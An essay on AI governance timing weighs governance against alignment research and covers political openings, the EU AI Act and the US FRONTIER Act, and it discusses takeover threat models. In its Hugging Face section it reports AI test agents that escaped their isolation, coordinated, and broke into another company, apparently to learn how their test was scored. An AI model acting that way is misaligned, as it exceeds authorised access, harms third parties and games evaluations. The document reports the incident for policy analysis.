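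Under this approach, developers would report safety test results and security precautions to a government office. Employees who warned officials about serious risks would have legal protection. Governments would test models themselves, pay enough to attract technical staff, and set security standards to stop foreign states from stealing models. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be tiny. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

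Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing it, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, one of the best systems of its time. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a threshold based on cost would still have missed a leading model, and changing the threshold would have taken a new bill. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count. They also suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

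In the option-value example, suppose test laboratories and incident reports raise the chance of an answer within the year from one third to two thirds. The value of waiting then rises from 1.6 to 2.4, if the policy window is certain to stay open. A government that already has staff and legal powers can also act sooner once it has the answer, so it loses less than 2 by waiting.

Critics could say that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures only collect information, and that they left out wider emergency powers because these could be abused. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation. Their reply is weaker for the flexible rules, since an agency that can redefine which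 models a law covers has real power over companies. Winter and Bullock accept this and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agency.

They argue less convincingly that, because the stakes are so high, governments should devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to keeping options open, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. But political capital is limited, and so is the number of people who can test an advanced model. The argument also doesn't help anyone choose between governance and technical research, because the same stakes would justify devoting almost unlimited resources to the research.

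Building capacity also requires political openings. Reporting duties and whistleblower protections are binding laws, even though they don't tell a company how to build its models. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a permanent legal basis, and they complain that politicians have treated a Senate bill on testing as a gesture with no serious chance of passing. If openings are as rare as advocates of putting governance first believe, a legislature may have to use one to build capacity and then hope for another when it wants to use that capacity. Their programme is therefore a good guide to what a legislature should pass first, but it gives little reason to think that the legislature can safely miss an opening.

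Someone also has to decide when preparation should end. Bullock (2026) admits that he can't promise everyone will agree on when AI systems have become dangerous enough to regulate. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* contains a partial remedy. If slowing down becomes necessary, officials would specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and would give companies incentives to move resources into safer work once they cross one. Setting the thresholds beforehand would make it harder for either side to keep changing them, though legislators could still ignore them.

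### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union wrote a broad binding law early, which advocates of waiting advise against. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and that draft covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added a section on general-purpose models, which developers can build into many different products.

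The additions did not fit perfectly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the drafters defined a "serious incident" with AI systems in mind and never adapted the definition for models, although the rules on models rely on it. Winter and Bullock praise the Act's procedures for updating its annexes but say that its core definitions are frozen. One of these definitions makes the law apply to models rather than to the companies that develop them, so a company that modifies a model often can't tell whether it has made a new one and taken on the duties that come with it.

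The Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 in fields such as employment and education, and in August 2027 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, an amending law moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply weren't ready.

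Advocates of waiting can fairly call that premature. Legislators set a date for the duties before anyone had worked out in detail how to meet them, and companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to. But the EU corrected the error in about eight months, before the duties took effect. In the option-value example's terms, the loss from this mistake was probably closer to 1 than to 4. The amendment loosened the law but also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

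In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) defend the EU's AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to allow innovation. They point to its regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under official supervision before selling it. Authorities can halt a test that goes badly, and developers who follow the agreed plan don't face fines. Sandboxes help regulators learn from small-scale use, but they don't let a regulator change a definition in the Act that a test has shown to be wrong.

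Having a 2021 draft of the AI Act let European legislators respond to ChatGPT faster, because they could add a section on general-purpose models to a bill that was already moving. The Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law, but it entered into force only about twenty months after ChatGPT's release. If the Commission had started from nothing in early 2023 and worked at the same pace, the rules on general-purpose models would have arrived in about spring 2026. This supports drafting early, but it gives less support to enacting early. If the European Union had hurried the 2021 draft into law before ChatGPT, it would have had to amend a statute instead of a bill.

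Moving a deadline is also the easiest kind of correction, because nobody has to agree on new definitions or duties. Changing the Act to regulate companies rather than models would be a much better test of whether the EU can correct an early law, because regulators and developers have organised their work around the present categories. Meanwhile, the high-risk duties will first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, so this part of the law has not provided early protection despite its early start.

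## The case that alignment research is the work that cannot wait

Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think alignment is the only problem humanity has to solve before superintelligence arrives, and that the AI can handle the rest. They therefore doubt that governance work done in the next few years will still matter later, though people who want rules soon and people who want to delay them agree that it will.

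### Leaving everything but alignment until later

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues against an "all or nothing" view that it says is common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, governance work done today will turn out to be either wasted or unnecessary. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and no institution will be able to repair the damage afterwards. If it is aligned, people can ask it to design their laws, agencies and treaties, and it will do this better than they could have.

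If this is right, alignment research should come before governance, because it loses all its value if it isn't finished in time, and delaying governance does almost no harm.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave some work to later AI. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until the AI arrives.

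One weakness of this argument is that an institution might be able to stop a company from building a misaligned superintelligence, even if it might be powerless against one that already exists. A good outcome requires researchers to find alignment methods that work and every leading developer to use them. Suppose the chance that researchers succeed is 60%, and the chance that developers then all use the methods is 50%, so the chance of both is 30%. A year of research that raises the 60% to 66% would raise the chance of both to 33%, while a year of governance work that raises the 50% to 60% would raise it to 36%. With other numbers, the research would achieve more. But someone who wants to postpone governance work has to show that it would have little influence on what companies build.

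### Problems that later AI could not solve

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, a period they call an intelligence explosion. Some of the problems it brings would arrive before any AI could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, since taking over is easier for an AI with powerful people on its side.

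Governments can sometimes postpone a problem until AI can help with it. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would give people time to work out with AI's help how to share space. But countries would have to negotiate that agreement first, so even leaving a problem to later AI can require early governance work.

Other opportunities may disappear before superintelligence arrives. Countries are now settling norms on autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one had stayed in force, almost unchanged, for nearly sixty years.

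Institutions also have delays that more intelligence doesn't necessarily shorten. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been because the agency must give at least fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials take years to learn a subject. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen well before.

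MacAskill and Moorhouse's most original argument concerns agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could promise that whichever of them develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country would rather be sure of 20% of the world's power and resources than have a 20% chance of all of it. This is true if each additional share is worth less to a country than the one before. For example, if a country values a share s at √s, and the two countries' chances of winning are 20% and 80%, the weaker country values a guaranteed 20% at √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble at only 0.2. The stronger country values a guaranteed 80% at about 0.89 and the gamble at 0.8, so both prefer the deal. Once the stronger country has won, though, sharing is worth 0.89 to it and keeping everything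 is worth 1, so it has no reason to share.

For the same reason, the deal is worth little unless something forces the winner to keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and they hope that AI will help. If the AI that could enforce the agreement arrives only after one country has won, it comes too late. Their domestic version is easier to achieve. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should control the government, and courts and legislatures already exist to enforce limits on power.

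Early work can also affect how people use superintelligence. Procurement rules or worries about confidential data may prevent officials from consulting the best AI in a crisis, and a government could start to fix that now. Developers can decide whether an AI adviser flatters a politician or challenges him. They also have to decide how an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president should respond to a presidential order that may be unconstitutional.

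MacAskill and Moorhouse show that some governance work loses value if it is delayed, but they don't show that it loses more than alignment research does. They include the risk of an AI takeover among the problems that people need to prepare for early. Much of what they want done soon also differs from what Anthropic or Wiblin asks of Congress. They support compulsory safety testing, partly because it would slow development, but they think such rules would probably need international agreement to work. A reader who accepts their argument might spend the next year on space law or government procurement.

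### What Ord recommended in 2014

In the 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks how the value of an hour's work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, depends on when someone does it. He describes five effects, one of which favours waiting.

The further away a danger is, the less anyone knows about the form it will take, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then discover that the danger lay in another part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was more important. The same effort would achieve more later, when people know what is needed.

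The other four effects favour starting early. Ord calls one of them course setting. The sooner people correct a field that is heading in the wrong direction, the less effort they waste. Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree, better management or political influence, and those who make it early have longer to use it. Growth comes from work that produces more work later. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment to a cause could very well produce a hundred extra hours of work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

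The last effect is serial depth, the number of steps in a project that must happen one after another, no matter how many people work on it. A builder cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before finishing the structure of the ninth. If research works the same way, hiring more researchers may not make up for a late start.

Ord concluded that people should first build resources such as money, supporters and political influence, which they can use for whatever turns out to matter, and leave most direct research on particular risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, and that work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much if done early. If he meant the same baseline for both estimates, an hour of early recruitment would be worth more than a hundred hours of early research. He made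 exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real, win academic respect for the field or help it raise money.

This supports part of the case for putting governance first. People who get to know legislators or train policy staff are building a resource with many uses. Writing a detailed law is direct work, and the difficulty of foreseeing later AI systems limits it as much as it limits technical research. A law written in 2014 for the AI systems of the time would have had no provisions specific to large language models, which did not exist yet.

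### When decades become years

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median among leading AI researchers was 2050.

Growth loses most of its advantage if only a few years remain. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times larger in 25 years, which is close to Ord's hundred hours for one, but only 1.7 times larger in three years. A five-year doctorate doesn't help with a problem that arrives in four years. Course setting saves less because there is less time to go wrong. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait, since researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Direct work on both alignment and governance therefore gains value relative to building resources, and people who already have political influence have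 more reason to use it now.

But nobody knows that only a few years remain. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Ord (2026) argues that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI instead of choosing one. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

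Ord uses the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. A one-in-five chance of being too late leaves it with 80% of its expected value. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median date of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If his dates are right, the same book keeps less than half its expected value. Ord guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time.

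He has also changed his advice about direct work. He argues that safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so an extra person adds more today, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. This argument applies to both fields, so it doesn't favour either. His warning that politics may change is less encouraging for people drafting laws for today's Congress. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the president will be whoever wins the election after next, the leading AI companies may be different, and regulations that are unthinkable now may be popular.

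### Research that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the best-known argument from serial depth in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagines that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a human across most tasks, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that researchers work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that extra staff cannot shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24, even if it lets researchers finish all 900 years of the parallel work.

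Soares thinks that observing how AI systems behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, while theoretical work is more serial. A field may adopt slightly wrong concepts, train a generation in them, and progress only when some younger members find better ones. He sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics. He made this argument against researchers who excuse work that makes AI more capable by saying it helps alignment even more. He thought they were using up time that nobody could replace.

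Commenters on his post objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up when more people join, as it did in wartime. One reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Another commenter said that people may not know which serial work they need until they have done parallel work. A third suggested that researchers could align each generation of AI well enough for it to help align the next, as long as capabilities don't advance faster. This would shorten the serial part if AI systems can do alignment research and people can check the results.

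Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any of the other effects he described. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he couldn't say whether the benefit outweighed the risk of working on the wrong problem.

How much a delay matters depends on the length of the serial part. If the research takes S years and advanced AI arrives in T years, starting a year late changes the outcome only if T falls between S and S + 1. If T is larger, the researchers finish in time despite the delay, and if it is smaller, they run out of time even if they start today. If alignment needs 25 years and AI arrives in ten, funding more research now won't finish it in time, and the only remedy is to slow AI down through governance.

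Published forecasts allow a rough estimate for a shorter project, such as research that takes four years and is useless until complete. If Ord's one-in-five chance is spread evenly over five years, the research has an 84% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and 80% if it starts next year, so waiting a year reduces its expected value by about 5%. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current presidential term and 35% during the next, or about nine percentage points a year. On that forecast, delaying the project's start from January 2027 to January 2028 lowers its chance of finishing in time from about 54% to 46% and reduces its expected value by about 16%.

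A new agency that needs four years to get through the legislature, hire staff and write its first rules loses as much by starting late as theoretical research that takes four years. Doubling the number of officials would hardly have halved the time the EU took to pass its AI Act. Soares could reply that frightened legislators sometimes act within weeks, while nobody can produce a new theory on demand. That is a good reason to think passing a law is less serial than theoretical research, but it doesn't apply to training the people who will enforce the law.

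## How long political openings last and whether they return

The case for putting governance first holds only if political openings are rare as well as brief. Frightened legislators sometimes act within weeks and sometimes hold hearings for months without passing anything. Political scientists have measured public attention, legislative agendas and enacted laws separately, and how long openings last and whether they return depends on which of these is measured.

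### What political scientists have measured

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that the American public seldom concentrates on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem remains unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem. Once they learn what the remedy would cost and who would pay for it, their interest fades and another problem replaces the first. Downs reasoned from examples and gave no average length for a cycle. He also observed that agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlive it. Such lasting institutions are much of what advocates of putting AI governance before technical research hope for.

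Downs expected attention to fade fastest when most people don't suffer from the problem themselves. By that reasoning, worries about a future loss of control over AI should fade faster than worries about jobs or electricity bills.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He used news coverage and testimony to Congress to measure how far each kind of event changed the agenda. The effect depended on the size of the disaster and on whether people were organised to make use of it. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and the testimony afterwards was mostly about relief. Birkland measured agendas, so his results don't show what share of disasters led to a law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 did lead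 to one. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for some fourteen years, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the spill.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin studied US states over about twenty-five years in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). They found that a mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced in a state by 15% over the following year. In states with Republican legislatures, it also raised the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions by 75%. In states with Democratic legislatures, they found no significant effect on enacted laws. In the US Senate, 54 senators voted to extend background checks after the killings at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, six fewer than they needed. Congress passed its next major gun-safety law in June 2022, after another school shooting.

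International agreements have been just as uneven. Governments signed two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to reforms in the United States but no treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed issues such as nuclear power and pesticides through decades of news coverage and congressional hearings. They found long stretches in which a small circle of officials and companies ran policy undisturbed, interrupted by bursts in which outsiders got involved and changed it. They and their colleagues later studied yearly changes in dozens of categories of federal spending since 1947. If these changes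 followed a bell curve, about one in 16,000 would be more than four standard deviations from the average. Actual budgets contain far more changes that large, and also far more years in which almost nothing changes.

Baumgartner and Jones attribute this to friction. Officials can attend to only a few subjects at once, and a law has to survive several votes, so pressure builds until it can overcome all the resistance together. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) found that the pattern was more extreme for laws and budgets than for news coverage and hearings. A problem can therefore regain attention several times before legislators pass a major law on it.

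### From ChatGPT to the break-in at Hugging Face

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave advocates of AI safety their first big opening. They got rules on general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act, an executive order from President Biden, and government AI safety institutes in several countries, but they lost SB 1047 in California. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, blames the timing. Most of the dangerous capabilities did not exist yet, so the proposals imposed immediate burdens for benefits that voters would not notice for years. Advocates who had stressed AI-designed pathogens lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the models of the time posed little biological risk. Their opponents had also learned to work together. Leicht would have used the opening to focus on the safety institutes, which met much less resistance. He grants that his argument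 is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly.

By the summer of 2026 legislators had a real example of the harm. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

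People who work on AI safety had argued for years about whether such a warning shot would bring regulation. Optimists think a real incident persuades people whom forecasts cannot. Sceptics answer that a near miss by definition does little damage, so anyone who wants to can dismiss it as a fault the developer has since fixed. They also expect confusion about the cause, which may last until the public loses interest. Some add that an incident means little to people who have never heard the argument about AI risk, so advocates still have to do the slow work of persuasion beforehand.

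The sceptics were too pessimistic about attention. The cause was known nine days after the attack began, partly because OpenAI admitted it. On 23 July six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable AI models. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the six, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, called the break-in the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In September OpenAI endorsed binding rules, and 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

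They were closer to the truth about legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The break-in also did less to produce the FRONTIER Act than people credit it with. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had released a 269-page draft of the wider package on 4 June. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the seven weeks from that draft to a formal bill fast for Congress, but more than five of those weeks had passed before the attack, which gave the sponsors a vivid argument for a bill they were already writing.

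### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the companies are not legally required to keep their commitments.

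An agreement like this can close a policy window, because legislators may decide that the problem is solved. That had not happened by December. In an October survey cited by the National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. House Democratic committee leaders asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, which suggests that they did not trust the accord. The accord may also help people who want a law, since companies that have accepted outside auditors will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical.

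### What voters asked for on 3 November

Democrats took control of Congress in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than forty local and state measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans, PBS News reports in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

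Advocates of AI safety should be careful about claiming the 56% as support, because the category combined AI with data centers. A voter who opposes a data center because of her electricity bill does not necessarily want audits of frontier models. Voters were also more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News (2026) interpreted its exit poll as showing that the election was a referendum on Trump. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters connect AI with data centers. The majority who think AI does more harm than good oppose having a data center nearby. Most Republicans also oppose having one nearby, which gives their representatives some reason to compromise.

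An opening that comes from an election also has a timetable. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and sits for two years, although the National Law Review expects attention to shift quickly to the 2028 presidential race. Two years is plenty of time to pass an existing bill if it has the votes, but it is a short time to train a profession of AI inspectors.

### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

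The FRONTIER Act would apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). These companies would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Larger developers would have heavier duties. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

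Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

After the election Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The July version would have displaced state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she published a summary, but not the full text, of a version that would preserve state laws offering stronger protection than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would also require more incident reports, along with disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

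Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan might go ahead without him. This is a drawback of the larger opening. The Democratic majority lets Trahan ask for more, but the bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate, and those will be harder to get without Obernolte, its Republican co-author. She also has to reintroduce the bill, because bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends in early January.

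### What had become law by early December

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The measures closest to the subject stood as follows.

| Measure | What it does | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Commits six companies to internal controls and outside auditors | Signed 29 September, voluntary |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure, and makes new data centers cover their added power demand | Law since 3 December |
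| Three chip-export bills | Restrict sales of AI chips and chip-making tools to China, and require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips | Cleared for the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Tells state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for grid upgrades | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits, incident reports and risk plans from frontier developers | Under revision, not passed by either chamber |

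The chip bills advanced fastest at the end. Lawmakers had worked on them for months, and in 2025 Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. On 29 October 2026, the press broke the news of a national-security scandal at Nvidia. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that five weeks later the last senator whose approval the bills needed had signed off. The break-in at Hugging Face had led to less progress in almost five months. Part of the reason is that lawmakers were using the defence bill to pass the chip measures. That bill has passed every year for half a century, and a president can't veto one provision without vetoing the whole bill.

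A separate AI safety law would be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so all 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. If Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, vetoed the bill, they would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. The filibuster can stop even very popular bills. In September, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, but Senate Democrats then blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

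Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards, while others want a federal charter like a bank's. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. According to the National Law Review, comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major incident, and chip controls and children's online safety, which both parties support, have better odds.

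### Whether the next opening comes soon enough

People who doubt the urgency of governance work can point out that the political opening of 2026 was larger than the one ChatGPT created, and came less than four years after it. Leicht feared that the first round of advocacy had made later laws harder to pass, but the public and several companies had become far more willing to accept rules. Individual bills also get second chances. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed an AI transparency law that died in the state Senate in 2026, after the White House called it "unfixable". He beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June and can try again from the Senate in 2027, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

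Two openings are too few to establish a rate, but a simple model shows what a rate would imply. Suppose openings arrive at random, once every m years on average. The chance of at least one more in the next T years is then

1 − e^(−T/m).

If political openings arrive at random, once every four years on average, someone who shares Kokotajlo's median date of 2030 for AI that matches top experts has about four years left and a 63% chance of seeing another opening in that time. Someone who shares Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI has about twelve years and a 95% chance. If openings average only one a decade, which is roughly how long Congress took to return to gun safety, the chances fall to 33% and 70%.

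These figures are too high, because a law takes time to pass and take effect. If that takes two years, an opening has to come at least two years before advanced AI to be useful. With an opening every four years on average, the chance of another useful one within four years drops from 63% to 39%. Missing an opening is therefore a setback for people who expect advanced AI in the late 2030s, but those who expect it by 2030 may well not get another.

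The model probably underestimates how often attention will return, since more capable AI will presumably cause more incidents. But the model doesn't account for how severe those incidents will be, and an opening that follows a catastrophe is a poor replacement for one that followed a break-in at a software company.

### When a shock speeds development up

Alarm sometimes leads governments to speed up research rather than act cautiously. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Americans already had plenty of evidence of Soviet progress in rockets and nuclear weapons, but the launch made them feel they were losing a race. Within a year Congress had created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration and passed the National Defense Education Act to train more scientists. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had roughly tripled.

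Sputnik was a rival's success, whereas the Hugging Face break-in was an American company's failure, and that difference probably matters a lot. A Chinese model that suddenly overtook the American ones would be a closer parallel to Sputnik. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who wants safety rules, told Saxena that competition with China is already the argument he hears against them.

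The permitting law of 3 December shows how this can happen without a shock like Sputnik. Voters had just rebelled against data centers. Congress then finished a bill that gives opponents less time to challenge a project on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026). Trump presented it as a way to compete with China. The law meets one of the voters' complaints by requiring new data centers to pay for their extra electricity or generate their own. But it may leave communities fewer ways to stop projects they oppose, and it does nothing about the safety of the AI models inside them. Fifteen Democratic senators and 46 Democratic representatives voted for it (The Ritz Herald, *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*,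 2026).

Negotiators had been working on permitting for reasons well beyond AI, so the law wasn't simply a response to the election. It still fits Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin's finding that the party in power largely determined whether gun laws became looser or stricter after a shooting. From January 2027 the Democrats will control Congress and Trump will hold the veto, so the AI measures with the best chance of passing are those both can accept, such as cheaper electricity for households and fewer chips for China. For people who want safety rules, missing an opening is therefore worse than a simple delay, because others can use it to pass laws that speed up AI development.

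## Whether proposals drafted before a crisis shape the response to it

In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He therefore thought people like him should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until politicians were ready for them.

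*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay for people who worry about advanced AI, applies Friedman's advice to Washington. It argues that policymakers are easy to meet and often agree in principle, but do nothing because they are waiting for an event that would make the effort worthwhile. It recommends that advocates predict which crises might come, publish the predictions, and have a binder of proposals ready for when a prediction comes true.

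Friedman's second claim could be true even if his first, that only a crisis produces real change, is false. One reader of the essay disputed the first, saying that the Trump administration was making radical changes without a crisis. The second is close to the premise that the proposals that pass are those prepared beforehand. The strong version of that premise is that legislators enact a text somebody has already written, and the weak version is that they choose among ideas they already know. To tell which version holds, we need to know which proposals existed before each crisis, how quickly governments adopted them, and what governments changed in them.

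### The USA PATRIOT Act

The USA PATRIOT Act, which gave American police and intelligence agencies wider powers of surveillance, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Ward's *The USA PATRIOT Act*. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act* traces the law to a draft that the Justice Department circulated about a week after the attacks.

Much of the Patriot Act was drafted before the September 11 attacks. History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), written by a New York law professor, recalls that many observers saw the bill as a collection of proposals that Congress had repeatedly rejected. The rules on money laundering are an example. In 2000 the House banking committee voted 31 to 1 for a bill that would have let the Treasury cut suspect foreign banks off from American ones. Senate banking chairman Phil Gramm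 refused to take it up. After the attacks, the Patriot Act gave the Treasury a very similar power.

Congress still changed the draft a good deal. House Judiciary Democratic Staff's *H.R. 3162* (2001), an analysis finished three days before the president signed the law, marks sections that the administration had not proposed. The first two were a fund to rebuild damaged Justice Department offices and a statement condemning discrimination against Arab and Muslim Americans. Congress also made several surveillance powers expire at the end of 2005. Some proposals failed even in those six weeks. Legislators tried to add measures against internet gambling and a change to the conduct rules for federal prosecutors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2001) records that neither was included.

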